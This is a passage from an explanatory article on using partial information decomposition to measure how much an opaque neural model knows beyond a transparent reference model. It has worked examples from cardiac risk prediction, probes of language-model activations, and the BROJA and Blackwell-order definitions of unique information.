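# Measuring What an Opaque Model Knows Beyond a Transparent Reference Model

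## What does it mean for an opaque model to know more than a transparent one?

An opaque model is a predictor whose workings people cannot follow. Deep neural networks are the usual example, because even someone who can read all the weights learns almost nothing about how the network makes its predictions. A transparent reference model is one that people can follow, such as a points score or a single measurement with a cut-off. The two often predict the same outcome, and doctors, auditors and scientists then want to know how much useful information about that outcome only the opaque model provides. In principle, partial information decomposition (PID), a method from information theory, answers exactly this question. It splits the information two sources carry about a target into the part unique to each source, the part available from either one, and the part available only by combining them.

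Sudden cardiac death is one example. An implanted defibrillator can stop the disordered heart rhythm that causes it, but doctors have to choose the patients in advance. The only predictor in wide use is the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors measure it by ultrasound and treat 35% or less as a warning. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a neural network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from one region of Sweden, with outcomes taken from death certificates. They then tested it on 113,072 ECGs that they had set aside before starting. The yearly rate of sudden death was 7.0% after the 2.2% of ECGs with the highest scores, compared with 4.6% for patients with a reduced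 ejection fraction.

Only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group had the ultrasound's warning, a reduced ejection fraction, on record, so the two warnings rarely coincided. The yearly rate of sudden death was 10.7% among patients with both warnings, 6.4% with the network's alone, 3.4% with the ultrasound's alone, and roughly 0.6% in the sample as a whole. Each warning therefore gives information about risk that the other doesn't. Many patients in the network-only group had never had an ultrasound, but this doesn't explain the group's high rate, which was the same 6.4% among those with a measured, normal reading.

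An opaque model knows more than a transparent one if its signal separates cases that the transparent one lumps together, even if it isn't the better predictor overall. *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* (Thakur, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares QRISK3, the formula British doctors use for ten-year cardiovascular risk, with a neural network that scores photographs of the retina. Among 49,611 people, the two ranked patients about equally well (0.65 for QRISK3 and 0.64 for the network, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). But in every QRISK3 band, the ten-year rate of heart attacks, strokes and related events was 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points higher in the network's high-risk group than in the rest of the band. The seven authors, four of whom work for the network's maker, call the added clinical value modest. People in the network's high-risk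 group whose QRISK3 score was under 10% had an event rate of 7.7%, below the 10% at which British guidance recommends offering a statin.

### Target, reference and population

Y stands for the outcome or target, O for the opaque model's signal, and T for the transparent model's signal. How much information O adds to T about Y depends on what Y and T are and which cases we average over.

A model's AUC, the chance that it scores a case with the outcome higher than a case without it, can change with the outcome and the population. The network built by Obermeyer and colleagues had an AUC of 0.872 for sudden death in Sweden, but 0.717 in the same region for diagnosed ventricular arrhythmias, the rhythm disorders that cause such deaths. On American patients, with no retraining, its AUC for arrhythmias was 0.822. Part of that rise may come from record-keeping, since at equal predicted risk American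 patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have an arrhythmia in their files. The population and the recorded outcome changed together, as they often do when a model moves to a new hospital.

The reference can also change, in this case because of a discovery made with the network. Obermeyer and colleagues paired the network with a second one that generates ECG waveforms, and used the pair to morph low-risk heartbeats step by step into high-risk ones. The morphs showed a slurred downstroke in one of the twelve ECG leads, which the researchers had not found described before. The feature is easy to see, and they turned it into a simple measurement that predicts sudden death by itself. Adding that measurement to T reduces the information that O has and T lacks, even though the network hasn't changed.

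### What counts as the model's signal

"The opaque model" is also ambiguous. O can stand for a yes-or-no warning, the probability behind the warning, or the network's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes before it gives an answer. In the Swedish data, the warning covers the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs, which had a yearly death rate of 7.0%. The riskiest 0.2% had a rate of 11.0%, a difference that an analyst can see only with the probability.

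The gap can be much wider. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its answers couldn't separate valid conclusions from invalid ones (an AUC of 0.50). The margin between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89. A simple classifier that read the activations of an inner layer reached 0.96.

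The figures fall in that order because the network computes its margin from its activations and its answer from its margin, and each step can lose information about the verdict but cannot add any. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern for factual questions. Across three language models, scoring candidate answers from internal activations revealed on average 40% more knowledge than any score based on outputs. Reports of what an opaque model knows should therefore specify whether it was measured from activations, margins or answers. Measuring from activations raises a further problem, because the classifier that reads them may compute part of the verdict itself.

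### Entropy and information in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon put into its modern form in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y and p(y) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. For an event as rare as sudden death after 0.6% of ECGs, the entropy is only about 0.053 bits. No model, however good, can supply more than that about it on average, which is worth remembering when a medical study reports information values that look tiny.

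Mutual information is the drop in entropy that a signal brings:

I(Y;O) = H(Y) − H(Y|O).

H(Y|O) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen O. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness reports the result with 90% accuracy, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the report, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterward, the reported result is 90% likely to be right, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report provides 0.531 bits of information. A witness with 80% accuracy leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty and provides 0.278 bits of information.

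Conditional mutual information measures what a signal adds for someone who already has another:

I(Y;O|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|O,T).

If two witnesses are always right, either report alone provides 1 bit of information about the outcome, and the second report adds nothing to the first. Mutual information is zero only when the signal and the outcome are independent, so it also detects curved and irregular relations that a correlation coefficient would miss.

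*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) stresses that mutual information is an average, so it does not show which outcomes a signal is informative about. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome has three equally likely values. One source reveals whether the value is 2, and another reveals whether it is 1. Both provide 0.918 bits, so the difference between them is zero, even though each source provides information that the other lacks.

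### Splitting the information into four parts

Williams and Beer introduced PID to describe this missing structure. For two sources it has four parts. Redundant information, Red, is what either source gives on its own. Unique information, Uni(O) or Uni(T), is what one source has and the other lacks. Synergistic information, Syn, appears only when someone uses both sources together. Three equations tie the parts to quantities that Shannon's theory already defines:

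I(Y;O,T) = Red + Uni(O) + Uni(T) + Syn

I(Y;O) = Red + Uni(O)

I(Y;T) = Red + Uni(T)

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives I(Y;O|T) = Uni(O) + Syn. What O adds for someone who has T therefore includes both information that O provides by itself and information that O provides only in combination with T. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses this relation to compare successive steps in a language model's reasoning.

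*Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (Venkatesh, Gurushankar and Schamberg, 2023) gives an example in which all four parts are easy to see. The target is a message of four independent fair bits, M1 to M4. Z is another fair bit, independent of the message. The contents of the two sources, renamed O and T here, are as follows.

| Bit of the message | What O contains | What T contains | Kind of information |
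|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M1 | nothing | unique to O |
| M2 | nothing | M2 | unique to T |
| M3 | M3 | M3 | redundant |
| M4 | M4 ⊕ Z | Z | synergistic |

The sign ⊕ means exclusive-or, so M4 ⊕ Z is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Since Z is a coin toss, M4 ⊕ Z is 0 half the time whatever M4 is, so O alone gives no clue to M4. Z alone gives none either, but O and Z together determine M4. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this kind of case to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

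Each source here carries 2 bits about the message and the pair carries 4. Before PID, people usually summarised three variables with a single number, the interaction information, which up to its sign is I(Y;O) + I(Y;T) − I(Y;O,T). By the equations above, this equals Red − Syn, so in this example it is zero because one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of synergy. For the exclusive-or bit alone it is −1, and for years nobody had a good explanation of what negative information meant. Williams and Beer traced the puzzle to this mixing of redundancy with synergy.

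PID separates the two, but it has only three equations for four unknowns. For the four-bit message, one bit of each kind satisfies the equations, but so do 2 unique bits on each side with no redundancy or synergy, or 2 redundant and 2 synergistic bits with nothing unique. Readers can reject those alternatives because they can see the labelled bits inside O and T, but a neural network's risk score has no labels. An analyst therefore has to define one of the parts, usually redundancy, and then solve for the other three. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 competing approaches and no consensus.

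### A running example

The comparisons below use a smaller case. Y is a fair coin. O, the opaque model's signal, is right in 90% of cases and T, the transparent model's signal, in 80%, and neither error rate depends on how the coin fell. These are the two witnesses from before, so I(Y;O) = 0.531 bits and I(Y;T) = 0.278 bits. These figures don't show whether the two signals are wrong on the same cases. The table shows three very different patterns of error with the same two accuracies. Its entries are shares of all cases, and the last column gives the information that the two signals together carry about Y.

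| Pattern | Both right | Only O right | Only T right | Both wrong | I(Y;O,T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested errors | 0.7875 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 | 0.531 |
| Independent errors | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.636 |
| Never both wrong | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.725 |

With nested errors, T behaves like a copy of O with one reading in eight flipped at random. O is right 90% of the time whether or not the signals agree, so a person who has O can ignore T. With independent errors, agreement is good evidence of the outcome, because both signals are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in only 2%. In the last pattern, the signals agree in 70% of cases, and the outcome is certain when they do. In the other 30%, O is right two times in three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty in those cases, or an average of 0.275 bits across all cases.

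Subtracting the third of the three equations from the second gives Uni(O) − Uni(T) = 0.253 bits in every error pattern. When the errors are nested, T adds no information once O is known, so Uni(T) + Syn = 0, and if no part may be negative, both are zero. That leaves 0.278 bits of redundant information and 0.253 bits unique to O. When the errors are independent, the equations allow Uni(O) to be anywhere from 0.253 bits, where Uni(T) is zero, to 0.358 bits, where synergy is zero. If the signals are never both wrong, the upper limit rises to 0.446 bits. Choosing a value within either range requires a definition of redundancy.

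## Why not simply compare accuracy, explained variance or added information?

Most people compare two models by how often each is right, how much of the variation in the data each explains, or how much the second improves on the first. These measures are easier to compute than PID and don't require a definition of redundancy, so PID is worth using only if the simpler measures leave out something important.

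### Accuracy

In the running example, the accuracy gap between O and T is 10 points in all three error patterns, because it depends only on the two error rates and not on whether the models fail on the same cases.

Measuring the accuracy of someone who uses both signals would not distinguish the patterns either. Their best guess is always O's answer, because either the signals agree or O is more likely to be right, so they are right 90% of the time in every pattern. The patterns differ in how far the person can trust a particular guess. A shared answer is right about nine times in ten with nested errors, but always right if the signals are never both wrong. If they are never both wrong, a doctor could act at once on the 70% of cases where they agree and order another test for the rest. An accuracy score does not show this advantage, because a correct answer counts the same whether it was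 certain or a lucky guess.

Neural networks often share errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes, small predictors that read a property from a network's activations. In every dataset, two models' probes shared more errors on average than they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors reached 36% or 48% of the highest value that the error rates allow, depending on the kind of probe, so these pairs fall between the nested and independent patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. A transparent model works differently from a neural network and may share fewer of its errors, but finding out requires data from both models on the same cases.

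### Added information

Conditional mutual information, I(Y;O|T), does depend on the error pattern. It equals H(Y|T) − H(Y|O,T), and the first term is 0.722 bits, since T is right in 80% of cases. For the second term, with independent errors, the cases fall into two groups:

- The signals agree in 74% of cases (72% both right, 2% both wrong). The shared answer is right in 0.72/0.74 = 97.3% of these, which leaves 0.179 bits of uncertainty.
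- The signals disagree in 26% of cases. O is right in 0.18/0.26 = 69.2% of these, which leaves 0.890 bits.

Weighting each group by its size gives the result:

H(Y|O,T) = 0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364 bits

I(Y;O|T) = 0.722 − 0.364 = 0.358 bits

The same steps give the values for the other two patterns. The last column of the table is the co-information, discussed below.

| Pattern | Accuracy gap | Information O adds to T (bits) | Co-information (bits) |
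|---|---|---|---|
| Nested errors | 10 points | 0.253 | 0.278 |
| Independent errors | 10 points | 0.358 | 0.173 |
| Never both wrong | 10 points | 0.446 | 0.085 |

So O adds much more to T when the two models fail on different cases. But I(Y;O|T) is the sum of Uni(O) and Syn, and doesn't show how large each part is. With independent errors, between 0 and 0.105 of the 0.358 bits could be synergy, which O provides only to someone who also has T. Daube, Giordano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively comparing predictive models with the Partial Information Decomposition*, therefore warn against reading conditional information as one model's unique contribution.

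### Co-information

Co-information is the interaction information from the previous section, with its sign chosen so that it equals Red − Syn. It is also how much O's information about Y decreases once T is known. People use it to measure how much two models overlap. In the running example, it falls as the models share fewer errors.

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) explain in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* how much can be concluded from co-information. If no part of the decomposition may be negative, a positive co-information is the minimum redundancy, and the size of a negative one is the minimum synergy. Redundancy and synergy can both be larger by the same amount. The 0.173 bits for independent errors could therefore mean 0.173 bits of redundancy and no synergy, or 0.278 bits of redundancy and 0.105 bits of synergy. In the second case, all the information T provides is also available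 from O.

The problem is worse with a third model. Williams and Beer compare two systems, each with three sources. In the first, every source is a copy of the outcome. In the second, the sources are independent coin tosses, and the outcome is their combined parity (whether the number of heads is odd or even). The interaction information is +1 bit in both systems, even though any one source is enough to determine the outcome in the first and all three are necessary in the second.

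### Explained variance

When the target is a continuous quantity, such as a recording of brain activity, researchers often partition variance instead of information. They predict the target from O, from T and from both together, and record the share of its variance that each prediction explains, written R². Then they subtract:

unique to O = R²(O,T) − R²(T)

common = R²(O) + R²(T) − R²(O,T)

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) uses this method to compare a language model with 65 readable properties of word meaning. Of the variance in brain activity that the language model explained, the paper classed 71% as shared with those properties.

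The two formulas have the same form as conditional information and co-information, with R² in place of bits, and share their weakness. Daube and colleagues demonstrate it with three Gaussian variables: a set of measurements and two models' predictions of them. Each prediction has a correlation of 0.5 with the measurements, so each model alone explains 25% of the variance. Only p, the correlation between the two predictions, varies. The standard regression formula gives a joint R² of 0.5/(1 + p), and the other columns follow from it.

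| Correlation between predictions (p) | Explained by both together | "Unique" to each model | "Common" | Co-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.123 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.085 |
| −0.25 | 0.667 | 0.417 | −0.167 | −0.377 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | no lower limit |

In the last row, each model explains 25% of the variance, yet the "unique" share of each is 75% and the "common" share is −50%. The arithmetic is correct, although the result looks absurd. With every variable on the same scale, each prediction is half the true value plus noise, and at p = −0.5 the noise in one prediction is the exact negative of the noise in the other. Adding the predictions cancels the noise and recovers the data perfectly. This improvement is synergy, because it comes from combining the models, but the subtraction counts it in the unique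 share of both. Since the parts have to add up to 100%, the formula then subtracts the double count from the common share. "Common variance" is the sum of the two separate scores minus the joint score, so it is negative whenever the joint score is larger than that sum.

Statisticians call this effect suppression. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* describes the type in the last two rows, reciprocal suppression, where two predictors correlate positively with the outcome and negatively with each other. Van Santen and colleagues proved that, for three Gaussian variables, co-information is negative exactly when knowing one prediction strengthens the correlation between the other and the data. This already happens at p = 0, where the zero common variance might suggest that the models don't interact.

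A negative common share shows that something is wrong. According to Daube and colleagues, some neuroimaging researchers adjust such values with ad hoc corrections, which hides the problem. A positive share is easier to misread, because synergy may have cancelled part of the redundancy and inflated both unique shares with no visible sign. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) acknowledges that suppression probably inflated the unique variance of the models it compares with its own. Correcting for this could only have strengthened the paper's conclusion, because those shares were already tiny. The same argument can't be used to defend a large unique share reported for an opaque model.

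This matters more when there is more synergy. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019) applied one version of PID to competing predictions of brain activity in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, and found very little synergy. When synergy is this low, conditional information and unique information are nearly equal, but the researchers needed a PID to find this out.

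### Should synergy count as something the opaque model knows?

Researchers disagree about whether conditional information is flawed because it mixes unique and synergistic information. The case against it comes from work on knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how much the teacher still has to pass on. They rejected I(Y;O|T), with the teacher as O and the student as T, because of an exclusive-or example. Y is a fair bit, the student's signal T is an unrelated fair bit, and the teacher's signal O is Y ⊕ T. The conditional information is 1 bit, the maximum possible, although the teacher's signal alone predicts Y no better than a coin toss. Dissanayake and colleagues find this unintuitive and instead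 use the teacher's unique information, Uni(O), which is zero here. Under the BROJA definition of unique information, which they chose, a value of zero also guarantees that the student's signal carries at least as much information about the task as the teacher's.

Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, come to the opposite conclusion. They select a small set of input variables for a predictor, one at a time. They define the relevance of a new variable as its unique information plus its synergy with the variables already chosen, which equals conditional mutual information. In one of their examples, noise corrupts a measurement. A separate recording of the noise reveals nothing about the target by itself, but an analyst can use it to clean up the measurement. An analyst who kept only variables with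 unique information would discard the recording and get a worse predictor.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of O. The person choosing variables keeps the old ones, so synergy with them is a real gain. In the exclusive-or example, a student that replaced its own signal with the teacher's would still predict Y no better than chance, so it would gain nothing from the teacher. But a student with room for both signals could predict Y perfectly, so for that student the extra bit is worth learning. Dissanayake and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing for students too small to hold both signals, and much weaker for larger ones.

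### Replacing T or adding to it

Medicine already has names for these two uses. *Targeted test evaluation*, a guide to designing studies of diagnostic tests, distinguishes a replacement test, which takes the place of an existing one, from an add-on test, which doctors use after the existing one to improve the overall result. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* asks researchers to specify which role they have in mind. It also suggests that they report strong correlations between tests and consider whether one of the tests could be dropped. The retinal network from the previous section would bring no benefit as a replacement for QRISK3, but as an add-on it separates higher-risk from lower-risk people within every QRISK3 band.

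In bits, the gain from replacing T with O is Uni(O) − Uni(T), and the gain from adding O to T is the conditional information, Uni(O) + Syn. In the running example, replacing T gains 0.253 bits in all three error patterns. Adding O to T gains the same amount with nested errors, 0.105 bits more with independent errors, and about 0.19 bits more if the models are never both wrong. This difference is the information a person loses by discarding T after getting O. A hospital that wants to drop the transparent score needs to know that loss, and a comparison of accuracies doesn't provide it.

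Neither gain equals Uni(O), the information that only O provides. If no part of the decomposition can be negative, Uni(O) is at least the gain from replacement and at most the gain from addition. It also can't exceed I(Y;O), which is why it is zero in the exclusive-or example. These limits follow from ordinary mutual information, so they don't require choosing among the competing definitions of PID. When the limits are close, as with nested errors, the simple measures are enough.

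Synergy can arise in ordinary decisions, not just in contrived cases such as an exclusive-or. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss it brings to someone who uses it perfectly. The paper proves that the ratio of a signal's marginal value, to a person who already has other information, to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. If the loss is the logarithmic penalty commonly used for probability forecasts, the value alone is mutual information and the marginal value is conditional mutual information. Other losses can give very different results. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability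 of disease to only 6.5%, while two flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of 50%, the AI system's flag is worthless alone but valuable in combination with the doctor's. Measured in bits, however, the AI system's flag is worth more alone (0.0037) than to a doctor who already has an opinion (0.0030).

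## Does unique information say what a decision-maker would gain?

In the rare-disease example, measuring value in bits and measuring it by treatment decisions gave different answers about whether the AI system's flag was worth more alone or alongside the doctor's. Unique information is also measured in bits, so it could mislead a decision-maker in the same way. But its best-known definition is based on an idea about decisions. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) argued that if O has information about Y that T lacks, there must be some situation in which a person could use it to do better with O than with T.

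### The Blackwell order

A decision problem consists of the probabilities of the outcomes, a list of possible actions, and a payoff for each action under each outcome. A person sees a signal, works out how likely each outcome now is, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. O has unique information if it gives a higher expected payoff than T in at least one decision problem. Otherwise, someone who has T never has a reason to swap it for O.

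In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell published a theorem that makes it unnecessary to check every decision problem separately. O is at least as useful as T for every decision about Y exactly when adding noise to O can produce an imitation of T. Adding noise here means drawing the imitation at random, with probabilities that depend only on the value of O. The imitation must have the same statistical relation to Y as T does, which for a yes-or-no signal means the same error rates, but it can differ from T in individual cases. This ranking of signals is called the Blackwell order, and O is "Blackwell-sufficient" for T when it meets this condition.

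The easy half of the theorem is that if the owner of O can imitate T, they can apply any rule for acting on T to the imitation and earn the same payoff on average. The harder half is that if they can't imitate T, then T would be better than O for at least one decision.

In the running example, O is right in 90% of cases. Flipping one in eight of O's readings at random gives a signal that is right in 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of cases, whichever way the coin fell. That is T's accuracy, so O is above T in the Blackwell order. T is not above O, because adding noise to an 80% signal cannot turn it into a 90% one. This ordering holds in all three error patterns, although T actually behaves like a noisy copy of O only when the errors are nested.

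The order doesn't depend on how common each outcome is, provided that all of them can occur. If one risk score ranks above another in one hospital, it also ranks above it in a hospital with sicker patients, as long as each score's error rates among the sick and among the healthy stay the same. But in Williams and Beer's example with three outcomes, neither source ranks above the other. Each is better for a person who has to react to the value it identifies, and neither can imitate the other. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018) observe in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* that most pairs of signals have no ranking, so an opaque and a transparent model with many levels of risk will usually each have some unique information.

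### The BROJA measure

Blackwell's theorem settles whether O has unique information, but not how much. To get an amount, Bertschinger and colleagues added an assumption: it should depend only on how each signal relates to the outcome by itself, which means on the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T). Their reason is that these pairs already determine which decisions go better with O, since the person in the comparison uses one signal or the other and never both. They then defined

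Uni(O) = min I_Q(Y;O|T),

where the minimum runs over all joint distributions Q of Y, O and T that leave both pairs unchanged. This is the BROJA measure, after the initials of its five authors. In effect, an analyst keeps each model's accuracy fixed, rearranges their errors in every possible way, and looks for the arrangement in which O adds least to T. What O adds even then is its unique information. Anything more that it adds in the real data is synergy.

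In the running example, it is enough to vary one number, the share of cases that both models get wrong.

| Share both wrong | Arrangement | I(Y;O\|T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never both wrong | 0.446 |
| 2% | Independent errors | 0.358 |
| 8.75% | Nested errors | 0.253 |
| 10% | T wrong whenever O is | 0.269 |

O is least useful when the errors are nested. If the overlap grows further, O becomes slightly more useful, because T is never right alone and any disagreement means that O is right. All four arrangements have the same joint distributions of (Y,O) and (Y,T), so they all have the same unique information, which is 0.253 bits for O and zero for T. It is zero for T because T adds nothing to O when the errors are nested.

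Uni(O) is zero exactly when O can be imitated from T alone, which is the condition set by the Blackwell order. If Uni(O) is zero, then under some permitted Q, O adds nothing about Y once T is known, so Q's probabilities for O given T are a recipe for imitating O from T. The imitation has the same relation to Y as O does, because Q leaves the pair (Y,O) unchanged. Conversely, if such a recipe exists, following it produces a joint distribution that leaves both pairs unchanged and in which the imitation adds nothing to T, so the minimum is zero. *On extractable shared information* (2017) calls this equivalence the Blackwell property.

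Most decompositions proposed by 2017 satisfied the assumption about pairs, so it doesn't single out one measure. Among those with no negative parts, BROJA gives the largest unique information and the smallest redundancy and synergy. It is also the only one under which nobody can infer synergy from the two pairs alone. Bertschinger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because synergy should depend on how all three variables behave together. BROJA also adds up over independent parts of a system, so it gives the expected one bit of each kind for the four-bit message.

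### Two models with the same accuracy

The measure gives its most surprising result when the two models are equally accurate. Suppose that O is also right in only 80% of cases and that its errors are independent of T's. The models then agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, they are equally likely to be right. The uncertainty about Y falls from 0.722 bits with one model to 0.539 with both, so each adds 0.182 bits to the other. The next table gives the BROJA decomposition, in bits, for this case and for the original patterns.

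| Case | Redundant | Unique to O | Unique to T | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80%, nested errors | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 80%, independent errors | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90% and 80%, never both wrong | 0.278 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.194 |
| 80% and 80%, independent errors | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 |

In the last row, neither model has any unique information, although each is right while the other is wrong in 16% of all cases. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Unique Information and Secret Key Decompositions* that critics fault the measure for being zero too often, and give signals with equal error rates as the example.

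Uni(O) = 0 follows from the definition because the two models have the same relation to the outcome, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the expected payoff of any decision. The 0.182 bits come from seeing whether the models agree. Agreement raises confidence from 80% to 94%, and disagreement lowers it to 50%. A person with only one model can't see this, so it is reasonable to call the information synergy. But Uni(O) = 0 does not mean that the opaque model can be thrown away. Definitions of redundancy that use the full joint distribution can also divide the information differently.

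Blackwell's order has the same limit, because it compares signals for a person who has no other information. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) asked when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of the person's goals and other signals. Their condition is much stricter than Blackwell's. Every reading of the better signal must either reveal the outcome or determine the weaker signal's reading. O does neither in the running example, even with nested errors. A person who knew which cases T got wrong would prefer T to O, because they could reverse T's answers in those cases and always be correct.

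### Deficiency and the cost of using T instead

Unique information does limit how much a decision-maker can lose by using T in place of O. The argument goes through deficiency, an idea that Lucien Le Cam introduced to measure how far one signal falls short of being able to imitate another. Banerjee and colleagues use a version in bits:

δ(O\T) = min E[ D( P(O|Y) ‖ P(O′|Y) ) ].

Here O′ is an imitation of O that someone makes from T alone, the minimum runs over all such imitations, and E is the average over outcomes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution serves as a substitute for another. In the running example, the best imitation of O is T itself, because extra noise would only take it further from 90% accuracy. The deficiency is

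0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.053 bits.

Venkatesh and colleagues describe deficiency and the BROJA measure as two answers to one problem, in which someone who has T wants to behave like a person who has O. Deficiency measures how far the best imitation falls short when they use only T. The BROJA measure is the number of bits about Y that they would need from the outcome itself to make the imitation perfect. Here the best imitation using only T is off by 0.053 bits, and making it perfect would take 0.253 bits from the outcome.

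The bound on losses takes three steps. Start with the best rule for acting on O, and apply it to the imitation O′. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss rises by no more than the total variation distance between O and O′, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality then limits this distance by the square root of half the divergence, with the divergence in natural units. In bits, this gives

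extra expected loss ≤ √(δ(O\T) × ln 2 / 2).

Banerjee and colleagues proved this for deficiency. Venkatesh and colleagues pointed out that BROJA unique information is never smaller than the deficiency, so the bound still holds with Uni(O) in its place, though they warned that it may be loose. In the running example, the extra loss is largest when the person has to guess Y and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Errors then rise from 10% to 20% of cases, an extra loss of 0.10. The bound is 0.135 using deficiency and 0.296 using unique information, which is about three times the true maximum.

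Because the bound depends on the square root of unique information, small values are less reassuring than they look. Unique information would have to be below 0.0003 bits to guarantee an extra loss of at most 0.01. The bound limits what anyone can lose by staying with T when Uni(O) is small, but a large Uni(O) doesn't show that using O would improve any particular decision.

Part of the looseness comes from turning deficiency into a full PID. If each model's unique information were simply its deficiency, redundancy would be the rest of that model's information. That would be 0.531 − 0.053 = 0.478 bits for O and 0.278 − 0 = 0.278 bits for T, which O can imitate perfectly. Redundancy must be the same for both models, and it can't be 0.478 bits because T has only 0.278 bits in total. Banerjee and colleagues therefore take the smaller value, and the PID equations then raise Uni(O) to 0.531 −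 0.278 = 0.253 bits.

Of those 0.253 bits, 0.053 are deficiency and 0.200 are added so that the redundancy is the same whichever model it is calculated from. Venkatesh and colleagues call the added amount the "cyan region", after its colour in their diagram, and say they don't know how to interpret it or why it should count as unique to O. The BROJA measure doesn't need this adjustment, because its redundancy is already the same for both models. But it also gives 0.253 bits, so about four fifths of O's unique information only loosens the bound on losses.

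### Unique information as a secret key

Cryptography gives the number of bits a more exact meaning. In a long series of independent cases, Alice sees Y, Bob sees O, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees T. Alice and Bob send messages that Eve can read, and try to agree on a string of bits about which she learns practically nothing. Banerjee and colleagues proved that if Alice may send one message and Bob none, the number of secret bits per case cannot exceed the BROJA value of Uni(O). Alice and Bob can always achieve at least I(Y;O) − I(Y;T). In the running example, this minimum equals the upper limit, so the rate is 0.253 bits per case whatever the pattern of errors.

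The match no longer holds if Bob can reply. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with five equally likely combinations of three bits, one bit each for Alice, Bob and Eve. Every pair of bits has the same joint distribution, so nobody has unique information, yet Alice and Bob can create a secret key by exchanging two-way messages. If Eve can alter the messages, no key is possible when unique information is zero. Rauh and colleagues conjecture that when Eve can only listen, two-way messages always allow at least Uni(O) secret bits per case.

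Venkatesh and colleagues object that this interpretation is hard to apply in fields such as neuroscience, where the eavesdropper may have no counterpart. The same objection applies to a hospital comparing two risk scores. The result shows that the amount of unique information has a precise operational meaning, but for a different task from a doctor's decision.

### Measuring the payoff directly

Someone who knows which decision they face can skip unique information and calculate the payoff. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define R(S) as the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal S, knows the true probabilities and always takes the best action. The complementary information value of O over T is then

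R(T and O) − R(T).

With the logarithmic penalty for probability forecasts, the gain from adding O to T is again conditional mutual information. The best policy is to state one's true beliefs. The average penalty is then H(Y|T) with T alone and H(Y|O,T) with both signals, and the difference is I(Y;O|T).

Few real decisions have logarithmic rewards. Suppose an action is worth +1 if Y = 1 and −9 if Y = 0, while doing nothing is worth 0. An operation that helps the sick and badly harms the healthy has roughly this structure. If the probability that Y = 1 is p, acting is worth p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 on average, so it is better than doing nothing only when p is above 90%. T never raises the probability above 80%, and O raises it to at most 90%, where acting is no better than doing nothing. The best expected value with either model alone is therefore 0, so replacing T with O gains nothing, even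 though O has 0.253 bits of unique information.

The gain from adding O to T depends on the error pattern:

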